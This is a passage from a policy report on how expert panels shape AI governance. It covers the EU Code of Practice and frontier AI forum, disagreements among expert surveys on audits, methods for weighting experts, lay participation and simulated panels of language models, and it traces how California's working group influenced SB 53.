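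Other participants were more concerned about time than favouritism. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. A company with a large policy team can respond to a long draft in two weeks far more easily than a charity with one person working on the subject.

Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral had committed to sign the Code by the end of July, and Meta had refused. Meta had warned months earlier that it would not sign without significant changes.

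### A forum on competitiveness in 2026

In 2026 the AI Office convened another large group of experts, this time on how Europe could catch up in frontier AI. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* invited European AI developers, investors, industrial companies and other frontier AI experts, all at a senior level, to advise on how the Commission's Frontier AI Initiative could best improve the EU's competitiveness, sovereignty and security. Anyone interested could send a written statement, but the AI Office chose who attended.

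The forum first met online on the afternoon of 23 April, under the Chatham House Rule. The meeting was scheduled for four and a half hours. If 100 experts had shared that time equally in one session, each would have had less than three minutes, so much of the detail was probably in the written statements.

The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the findings of more than 100 experts, which the AI Office published on 15 July. The experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive. They named computing infrastructure and the energy to run it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also called for more capital for growing companies, better ways to attract and keep talent, and more legal certainty about training data. Some wanted public money to back a few risky projects in which Europe might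 take the lead.

Because developers outside Europe control most frontier models, the experts also advised the EU to secure access to them. They suggested working with trusted partners in the same position and using Europe's bargaining power, which they attributed partly to its large market, industry and regulatory strength. They asked for ambitious targets for 2030.

The brief shaped these answers. The question took official goals as given, as at the Oxford convening, so experts who doubted that Europe should try to build frontier models had little opportunity to say so. It also gave the experts no particular reason to discuss whether the Code's rules on external assessment were strong enough. The summary treats safety mostly as part of "security" and gives far more attention to investment and access.

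The treatment of copyright shows how much it can matter who is invited. During the drafting of the Code, writers' representatives argued that AI companies had used their members' books without permission and should have to disclose which ones. The forum described copyright in its findings as a source of legal uncertainty that holds back European developers. Its call was aimed at people who build, fund or study AI, and did not mention authors or publishers. Both descriptions of the problem may be accurate, but a minister who read only the forum's report would see copyright mainly as an obstacle to training models.

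The AI Office convened the forum and wrote the summary, which reports that experts "widely welcomed" the Office's own view that action must match the speed of the technology. Like the reports on the British workshops, the summary uses phrases such as "some recommended" rather than giving the number of experts who held each view.

The forum has a clearer route into policy than most of the other panels. The AI Office has promised to group the recommendations by priority, work with others to implement them and publish updates, although it says the report is not the Commission's official position. Those updates will be weak evidence of the experts' influence if they mainly concern computing infrastructure, because the Commission was already building AI factories and planning larger "gigafactories" when it invited the experts. A decision to back one of the riskier projects that only some of the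 experts recommended would be stronger evidence.

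## How far the experts' judgements can be relied on

A minister deciding whether to require outside audits of AI developers could find expert support for either choice. RAND's panel put mandatory audits among the least promising measures, while the 76 experts surveyed by Uuk's team chose third-party audits more often than any other measure. The panels also seem to disagree about voluntary alternatives. RAND's experts favoured voluntary safety standards, but the Demos Helsinki panel rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

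The panels answered different questions, had different members and worked at different times. The minister needs to know which of these differences best explains why they disagreed about audits. If it is the questions, both answers can be right. If it is the membership, at least one panel is a poor guide to expert opinion. If it is the timing, the newest result should count for more.

### Different questions, panels or dates?

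Different questions could explain why the two studies conflict. Uuk's team told respondents to assume a competent regulator, while Romanosky and colleagues also asked about feasibility.

The Demos Helsinki results support this explanation, because that panel judged both what it wanted and what it expected. Ojanen and colleagues report that its members preferred enforceable rules but thought softer, voluntary measures more likely. Their expectations, unlike their preferences, were close to the American panel's ranking. The wording may not explain the whole conflict, though, because RAND's panel was also unsure how desirable most measures were.

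Who is on a panel can also make a large difference to its estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) draws on a study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues in which two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with an AI model's help. The panels answered the same questions, but their average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. A drop of that size in the 76-expert survey would reduce agreement that audits work from 62–87 per cent to roughly 45–70 per cent, which would weaken the case for audits but probably not put them near the bottom of the list.

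The dates of the studies matter mainly for their judgements of feasibility. The two studies that favoured binding measures finished in 2024, and RAND's panel worked during the change of government in early 2025. A change of president can make an audit law less likely, but it hardly affects how well auditors would find flaws under one. Experts still looked to governments in late 2025, when a panel of 272 surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a median responsibility of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most AI risks.

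The wording of the question is therefore the best-supported explanation, though an experiment would be more convincing. A convener could divide one panel at random, ask half to assume a well-run audit law, and ask the other half to judge the law Congress would probably pass. If the halves disagreed as much as the RAND panel and the 76 experts did, the wording would be enough to explain the conflict. Until then, the minister should not average the results, because the average would not answer either question.

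### Accuracy when the answer is known

Reconciling the panels does not show that any of them was right. Researchers can measure experts' accuracy only on questions with known answers, and the results give reasons for both caution and confidence.

Overconfidence is a common problem. If a well-calibrated expert gives many ranges with 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten will contain the true value, but most people's ranges are too narrow. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked students for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure of, and more than 40 per cent of the true values fell outside them. Specialists in a particular danger may also overestimate the probability of extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting research in which subject experts often gave such outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters",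 people with an excellent record of prediction, did.

Feedback between rounds generally helps. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. These results fit the RAND experiments of the 1960s, but Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

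Feedback also makes experts agree more, whether or not they become more accurate. In a ransomware study by Steve Barrett and colleagues, which Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed, one measure of the spread of the human panel's estimates fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. The estimates may have moved towards the truth or only towards the panel's average.

### Weighting experts by their record

Most of the panels in these cases gave every member an equal say. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out an alternative in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The convener first asks the experts test questions from their own field whose answers the convener knows or will soon learn. Experts who do well then have more influence on the questions that matter.

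For each test question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one. The method produces two scores:

- **Calibration** compares where the true values fell with where they should have fallen. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
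- **Information** rewards narrow ranges, since an expert can be right every time by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Here is an invented example with ten test questions.

| | Expected if perfectly calibrated | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value below the low value | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Between the low value and the median | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
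| Between the median and the high value | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| **Share of the total weight** | | **77%** | **23%** |

B's narrower ranges earn twice the information score, but B missed the true value four times out of ten. Now imagine that A puts the chance of a major AI accident at 10 per cent and B puts it at 40 per cent:

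Equal weights: (10% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 25%

Cooke's weights: 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 40% ≈ 17%

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies by calculating the weights from some of the test questions and checking the results on the rest. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration with information. They scored higher because their answers were much more precise, although equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions. The choice of weights sometimes matters little. When Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level, performance weights and equal weights gave similar medians for 2050 under high warming.

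### Questions without an observable answer

Policy questions defeat some of these checks but not all of them. The table applies four checks to three questions about audits.

| Check | How many qualified auditors will there be in 2028? | Would an audit law reduce major accidents? | Should audits be compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with what happened | Works | Works only in part, because nobody sees the same country both with and without the law | Fails |
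| Weight experts by their record | Works | Works only if skill on the test questions carries over | Fails for the part that depends on values |
| See whether relevant new evidence changes the answer | Works | Works | Works, but does not show that the answer is right |
| Ask a second panel | Shows how stable the answer is | Shows how stable the answer is | Shows how widely experts share the view |

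A convener could test experts on AI policy by asking how long past audits took, or how many incidents companies reported last year. If an expert did well, their forecast of the number of auditors in 2028 might deserve more weight. But someone who predicts audit times accurately has no special claim to decide how much delay a country should accept in return for safety.

A study can be well run without anyone knowing whether its conclusions are correct. In RAND's ROMPER protocol, experts rate policies separately for effectiveness and for how easily governments could implement them. The team says it validated ROMPER in two studies, which recruited the planned number of experts, kept them through three rounds and examined where they agreed. Many Delphi studies lose much of their panel, so this is an achievement, and it shows that the procedure works in practice. But a panel can finish all three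 rounds and still agree on a policy that fails.

### Who counts as an expert

The panel of 272 was far larger than the others, and Saeri and colleagues published unusually detailed information about its members. Members needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, government AI agency or think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272, 228 met both conditions. Years of using AI at work, for example as a nurse with a triage system, would not have been enough to qualify.

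The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other respondents presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The panel covered 37 countries, but very unevenly.

| | Members | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Region** | | |
| North America | 91 | 43% |
| Europe | 76 | 36% |
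| Asia | 17 | 8% |
| Oceania | 15 | 7% |
| Middle East | 6 | 3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% |
| Africa | 2 | 1% |
| **Employer** | | |
| University | 102 | 45% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 24% |
| Company other than a frontier AI company | 30 | 13% |
| Government | 12 | 5% |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | 4% |
| Other | 20 | 9% |
| **Gender** | | |
| Male | 184 | 68% |
| Female | 71 | 26% |
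| Other | 14 | 5% |

Sixty-one members did not give a region. Even if all of them were from outside North America and Europe, people from those two regions would still make up 61 per cent of the panel.

The panel said that governments, other rule-makers and developers of general-purpose models had primary responsibility for most risks, but only 21 of the 227 members who named a type of employer worked for a government or a frontier AI company. This may matter for policy because university researchers may be more impartial than a company's staff, but they are less likely to know what a regulator can enforce on its current budget.

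### What a larger panel repairs

A large panel reduces the effect of chance. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average for a panel of n people is 20 ÷ √n, which is about 9 points for five people, 4 points for 24 and just over 1 point for 272.

In practice, the gain was smaller because members rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 raters for each risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average chance of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. For false information it was 12.8 per cent, with an interval from 8.9 to 18.1. The 18 of 24 risks reported to reach 10 per cent therefore include at least one, false information, that could well be below it.

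Adding more people of the same kind does not correct a shared bias. If volunteers for a study of AI risk rate the risks on average five points higher than other experts do, a panel of 2,700 volunteers will still be about five points too high, and its narrow confidence interval will make the wrong answer look more certain. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually concerned, especially about the risks they study. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a forecast of 1 per cent and a panel estimate of 10 per cent would meet that standard.

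A risk's rank can also depend on who rates it. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th when people with relevant expertise rated severity, but eighth when the whole panel chose its top three concerns.

The larger panel also included people already involved in the debate. Its named contributors include Elie Alhajjar, a co-author of the RAND study; Nicholas Caputo, a co-author of the Oxford paper; Marta Ziosi, who had answered the 76-expert survey; and Lisa Soder, who had argued publicly for compulsory outside assessments.

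The definition of catastrophe was broad, covering any of more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Two experts who both answered 10 per cent may have imagined very different events, and a minister who reads the figure as the chance of a million deaths could badly overestimate that risk.

The large panel shows clearly where experts agree. It reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where a group's median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues argue that better evidence could reduce disagreement over who is vulnerable, because it is mostly about facts. Disagreement over who is responsible is mostly about values, so asking more experts would not settle it.

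The study also cannot settle the dispute over audits, because the team did not ask the panel which measures would work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page for the study, nevertheless lists the need for rules and enforcement among the implications that "experts point to". Some panellists called for regulation in their comments, but the panel never rated voluntary action against binding rules. The implication is mainly the research team's own argument, based on the panel's ratings of responsibility.

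### The case for including lay people

The same panel judged that AI users and other members of the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. This is one reason to ask those people about policy, since they may notice harms that specialists miss and will have to live with the result. *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* (2026) describes a wider concern that AI governance may favour expert judgement and corporate self-regulation over democracy. Barnett and colleagues cite studies in which different groups identified and rated risks in significantly different ways, so a panel of specialists cannot simply be assumed to represent everyone else's views.

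Barnett's team tried to combine the knowledge of lay people and specialists. Lay people read short stories about AI causing harm in the media and proposed measures against it, including 31 against political manipulation. They rated how much they agreed with each measure and how high a priority it should be. The research team, which included specialists in law, policy and journalism, then estimated what each measure would cost.

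Some of the lay proposals were cheap and popular, such as asking news publishers to be open about their use of AI, which received the highest possible score for agreement and the lowest for cost. But lay people also supported governments taking legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, with an average agreement of 5.8 out of 7. The specialists ruled this out because it would conflict with freedom of speech and of the press.

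The main reply to calls for lay participation is that somebody has to know what is legally and technically possible. Most people cannot tell whether a test would detect a dangerous capability, and their support for a test does not make it workable.

The experts' power also needs limits. In Barnett's study, a single expert could have a measure marked as nonviable, and the experts agreed only moderately when they rated costs. A ruling that a law would violate press freedom also involves a judgement about values, on which lawyers in different democracies might disagree. It would be better to publish the reason for each veto and let the lay participants respond, perhaps with a narrower proposal.

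Even when both groups have given their ratings, someone must decide how much each counts. Barnett and colleagues score a set of measures roughly as follows:

Score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ can reverse the result. In this invented example, all ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Harm reduction | Cost | Public support | Score with equal weights of ⅓ | Score with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
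|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.10 | **0.59** |
| Labels on AI content | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | **0.30** | 0.30 |

Labels rank first when all criteria have equal weight, but audits rank first when harm reduction has the most weight. Experts cannot find the correct weights by research, so an elected government should choose them openly.

The Demos Helsinki panel favoured public participation, but several members warned against token exercises, and one thought it even more important to create governance mechanisms that citizens' views could feed into. Members suggested national citizens' assemblies on how to use AI, and public oversight of how the EU applies its AI Act. These are sensible places to start, because people can discuss what they want from AI in schools or hospitals without first learning how to evaluate a model.

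### Panels made of language models

Some researchers have started to replace human panellists with language models. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz instead give a language model five different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Each simulated expert makes an estimate and explains it, another instance of the model summarises the answers, and the five then revise their estimates.

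Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on three sets of hacking tasks for AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the simulated panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five or six percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between estimates and results almost disappeared or became negative, because the models had been relying on prior information about the agents, as a good human expert would.

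This result is impressive, but the task was much easier than judging a national audit law on frontier AI, because the models had a table of similar cases with known results. No such table exists for these laws.

On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's simulated panel was on average 5 points from one human panel, much closer than the two human panels were to each other. The match was worse for questions that were open-ended or about the distant future. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming, both models tested gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 from the human specialists. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

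Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, report even closer agreement in health care. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95 per cent of the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents, on subjects such as insomnia and back pain. The team told the model to use only evidence that was public at the time of each original study, but it may already have learned the published conclusions in training. A new comparison with six clinicians on 20 questions about insomnia was a better test, and the model's answers again agreed in direction with the experts' 95 per cent of the time. Its reasoning lacked practical experience, however, and the team recommends using it to assist human panels.

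A model's agreement with human experts is useful evidence if those experts were right. If a human panel overestimated a risk by 15 points and a model's estimate is within two points of the panel's, it is 13 to 17 points too high. A model could match both the RAND panel and the 76 experts on audits by answering each study's question as its panel did, but this would reproduce the conflict and give the minister no new reason to choose either side.

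Simulated panels also lack much of the diversity that makes a panel useful. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Changing the model made a bigger difference, of 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Five roles played by one model are closer to one opinion than to five, so Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty.

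Newer models may well make better estimates, but a conflict of interest would remain. The companies that decide how the leading models are trained would also have to comply with an audit law. A ministry that asked one of those models whether audits should be compulsory would have reason to question even a well-argued answer. Barnett and colleagues, who used a model to predict how much harm lay people would think a measure prevented, say that such simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them.

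Simulated panels may be most useful for helping a convener find and correct ambiguous questions in a draft questionnaire before human experts answer it. In the ransomware study, the briefing listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000 from those who did. Human experts estimated how AI would change the average payment, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, which brought GPT-5.1's estimate within 6 per cent of the human median.

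## What decides whether governments use the results

An accurate panel can still have no effect on policy. A workshop influences a government only if the government makes a decision it would not have made otherwise. If a minister praises a report but had already chosen the measure it recommends, the report did not influence that choice. A report can also have influence that nobody mentions, for instance by persuading an official to delete a bad clause before the draft becomes public.

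Outsiders have to infer whether a workshop influenced a government's decision, because nobody can see what the government would have decided without it. The table ranks four kinds of evidence of influence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The policy matches the advice | Britain never made red teaming compulsory, and the 2023 workshop had advised against a mandate built around it | Ministers may have had other reasons |
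| An official text cites the work | The US report on open models cites papers by people who attended the meetings | Officials can add a citation after making up their minds |
| An official says what mattered | Andy Burnham credited AISI and conversations with AI companies and other leaders | Officials forget, and may want to flatter someone |
| A draft changes, and the record connects the change to the advice | The EU Code's second draft changed its rule on outside assessment after feedback | Somebody else may have asked for the same change |

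The value of each kind depends on how often it would turn up without any influence:

Odds of influence afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | influence) ÷ P(evidence | no influence)

Suppose an observer starts with a 20 per cent chance that a workshop influenced a bill. The bill requires incident reporting, which the workshop recommended, but so did a dozen other groups. If the bill would include this requirement 90 per cent of the time with the workshop's influence and 60 per cent of the time without it, the chance rises only to 27 per cent. Suppose instead that the ministry rewrote a clause a week after the meeting to close a gap that only the panel had noticed. If that would happen 30 per cent of the time with the workshop's influence and 1 per cent of the time without it, the chance rises from 20 to 88 per cent.

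### California's working group on frontier models

The best-documented case of influence comes from California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on any empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

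Newsom then asked for one from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments and published the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles based on published research and on the history of the internet, tobacco and energy, and endorses no particular bill.

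Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. The table compares the working group's advice with the law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law's text comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers should disclose more about training data, safety, security, testing before release and how people use their models | Large developers publish their approach to catastrophic risk and summaries of their assessments, but need not disclose data sources or track use |
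| Outside assessment | "Essential", with legal protection for independent researchers | Developers describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any; no protection for researchers |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, starting with a narrow set of harms | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too |
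| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law; covering contractors has benefits and costs | Covers warnings of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Thresholds | Do not rely on computing power alone, avoid generic measures of company size, and allow for updates | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue; a state department recommends updates every year |

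The law matches the advice most closely on incident reporting. On thresholds, it follows the advice to combine measures, but one of them is a company's revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against customary measures of company size, though they accepted that such a measure could make sense if lawmakers wanted to shield start-ups, which was Wiener's stated reason.

### Tracing the advice through the drafts

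SB 53's successive versions are better evidence than the match. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the version the California Senate passed on 28 May 2025 was a whistleblower bill. It also included a plan for a public computing cluster. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that some safety advocates were disappointed that the early version required no reporting or audits.

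On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that added much of what had been missing. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations. A week later, the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual outside audits from 2030. Its staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributes this addition to the report and explains that waiting until 2030 would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

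Some of the law's wording also came from the report. Bommasani and colleagues list three practical tests for a threshold: how early a developer can know whether a rule applies, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law instructs the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three points in the same order. Several of the law's opening findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word. One principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments of transparency. The matching finding omits third-party evaluations, and by then the legislature had removed the audits.

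The politicians credited the working group. At a hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said that he had incorporated "aspects" of the report and then negotiated changes with interested parties, including the governor's administration. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* went further, saying that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also says that the law builds on the report. It quotes a more careful statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

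Both politicians had reasons to praise the report generously. Newsom had commissioned it, and Wiener needed Newsom, who had vetoed his last bill, to sign the new one. The drafts and the borrowed wording are therefore better evidence of the report's influence than the praise.

SB 1047 had already contained safety protocols and audits, so Wiener did not need experts to suggest them. The report probably affected California's later law by helping him put some of these measures back and helping Newsom accept them. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState, so it was hard to dismiss the group as supporters of the old bill.

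But Newsom may have signed SB 53 mainly because it was much less strict than SB 1047. SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first offence that caused serious harm, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. There is strong evidence that the working group changed the text of the law, but much weaker evidence that California would have had no such law without the group.

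### Someone who is waiting for the answer

Newsom had asked for the report, had said what he needed from it, and would have to sign or veto the next bill. Few of the other panels had anyone in that position. No agency is known to have requested the AI Pathways forecasts, and RAND began its crisis exercises on its own initiative. Romanosky and colleagues address "decisionmakers" in general, so a governor, a member of Congress and a company's head of safety can each assume the advice is for someone else.

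A convener can ask a named official early on to promise a written reply by a set date, to find out whether anyone is responsible for the question. If no official agrees, the workshop may still be worth holding for its research value, but its organisers should not expect a decision to follow.

A politician who commissions a panel also limits what it examines. Newsom asked how to support the use of generative AI and reduce its risks, so the group had little reason to consider whether California should slow development. Its report leaves out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. A politician can also commission experts to put off a hard choice. Developers had none of SB 53's duties under Californian law during the year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53.

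### Results that arrive late

Hicks and colleagues published the conclusions of the British red-teaming workshop 49 days after it met, too late for the government's discussion paper. RAND's Delphi report took about 13 months.

Some of that delay improves quality, since RAND puts its research reports through peer review. But if California's working group had held back its March 2025 draft for 13 months, the report would have appeared in April 2026, too late to inform SB 53, which Newsom had signed more than six months earlier.

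The group avoided this problem by publishing a draft and revising it in public. Lawmakers could read the main ideas three months before the final version, and critics could still correct them. A Delphi team could likewise publish provisional ratings within weeks and the full analysis later. An early error might spread before anyone corrects it, but that risk is probably worth taking for feasibility ratings because they go out of date quickly.

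Informal briefings, which officials at the British workshop may have given, can also avoid the delay, but they leave outsiders with little evidence of influence.

### Changes of government

The people who wanted a panel's advice may leave office before the government acts on it. The federal report on open models lost its political support less than six months after publication, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. In Britain, ministers who had planned a frontier AI bill were replaced by ministers who did not want one. In California, by contrast, Newsom and Wiener both stayed in office from the veto to the signing.

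Advice is better protected in a statute than in an executive order, because a successor needs a legislative majority to repeal a statute. But the federal government can override a state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

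A convener can prepare for an election by having the panel explain the problem in terms both parties use, because such advice has a better chance of surviving than advice tied to one president's order. A panel could also address its advice to permanent officials, who usually remain when ministers leave.

### How companies influence the result

The audit requirement lasted less than two months. A second staff analysis from the same Assembly committee, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, lists the changes lawmakers had made since July "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, they had excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.

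The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes to the whistleblower rules. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the paper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm if insiders revealed proprietary information. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before supporting the bill. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with his office, citing a legal exemption.

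These findings show that companies had access and wanted a narrower law, but not which company obtained which change. The companies' objections may have been valid. Qualified auditors were scarce, and Gandhi defended the narrower whistleblower rules as a balance between public safety and trade secrets. Wiener may also have made the concessions because he thought Newsom would veto a stronger bill, leaving none of the working group's advice enacted. TechNet and the state chamber of commerce still opposed the final version unless Wiener amended it further.

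Cautious wording in the report made some changes easier to defend. The experts weighed whether to protect contractors but did not recommend it, although the San Francisco Public Press writes that they did. Bommasani and colleagues say that broader coverage may strengthen accountability but also costs more. At the September hearing, after contractors had lost their protection, the committee's chair could still say that the governor's group had backed whistleblower protections. If the group had recommended covering contractors, lawmakers could still have refused, but they would have had to explain why.

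The law protects some employees before harm occurs, so the newspaper also goes too far in saying that employees have no protection until then. It covers an employee in a safety role who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This is a high threshold, because such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

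Lobbyists can also use one state's law to weaken a bill in another. Leading the Future, a political fund that received millions from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked to weaken a New York AI safety bill that was stronger than California's SB 53, a law that experts had helped to strengthen. The fund and OpenAI urged New York's governor to bring the bill into line with SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. She proposed replacing the whole text with language taken nearly verbatim from SB 53, though the bill's sponsors kept some of their stronger provisions.

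### What companies allow experts to know

Companies can also influence a panel before it meets, because they hold much of the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models after release. Some developers' terms of service prohibit safety research by outsiders, and those who do it risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for such research.

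The report compares this situation with that of the tobacco and oil industries, which knew more about the dangers of their products than they told governments. It adds that AI companies need not have the same motives. Much of its evidence that risks were growing, which strengthened the argument for regulating the companies, came from the companies themselves. Google, for example, had disclosed that one of its models crossed an early-warning threshold for the ability to help with cyberattacks.

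Still, a panel that depends on voluntary disclosure can assess only the dangers that developers choose to test for and report. This is one reason the working group emphasised rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting. Such rules will give the next panel better data even if they don't prevent accidents directly.

The advice on outside assessment returned in a weaker form. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Neither law restores the compulsory audit. But if the registry helps the auditing profession grow, it will weaken the argument that there are too few auditors, and the 2025 advice may still have an effect that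 nobody could have measured when SB 53 passed.

### Anonymous views and the convener's aims

A government may have good reason to ignore a report if it cannot tell whose views the report contains. The California group named its writers and 24 reviewers of the draft, but summarised the public comments without naming who made them. Universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the 60 or more submissions. Some comments warned against overregulation, but readers cannot tell whether these came from one start-up or from every leading developer.

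Anonymity can protect an employee who speaks frankly, but the legislature's closed negotiations over SB 53 were harder to justify because most people requesting changes were professional advocates. A public log of each requested amendment and the organisation behind it would have answered most of the newspaper's questions without exposing any whistleblower.

An official who does not share the convener's aims can also easily set the results aside, even if the panel did careful work. The Future of Life Institute wanted policies that reduce existential risk, Carnegie wanted common ground at Bellagio, and the European Commission wanted advice on competitiveness. Funding can also lead officials to set results aside. Philanthropic gifts paid for part of RAND's crisis exercises, and some AI safety organisations take money from AI companies.

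When a convener discloses its interests, readers learn that the results may be biased but not by how much. Two conveners with opposed aims could guard against bias better by agreeing on the questions and the panel in advance. If an industry association and a safety group jointly asked experts how long an audit takes, neither could easily reject the answer.

### The same people on several panels

Ideas often reach governments through people who take part in one panel and later help draft an official text. Several people involved in California's report also had roles in the cases described earlier.

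| Person | Role in California | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Bommasani | Lead writer | Vice-chair for the EU Code; co-author of the survey of 76 experts |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-leader | Signed the Bellagio paper |
| Daniel Ho | Senior adviser | Spoke at the Princeton–Stanford workshop |
| Yoshua Bengio | Reviewer | Chair for the EU Code; reviewed Britain's 2023 discussion paper |
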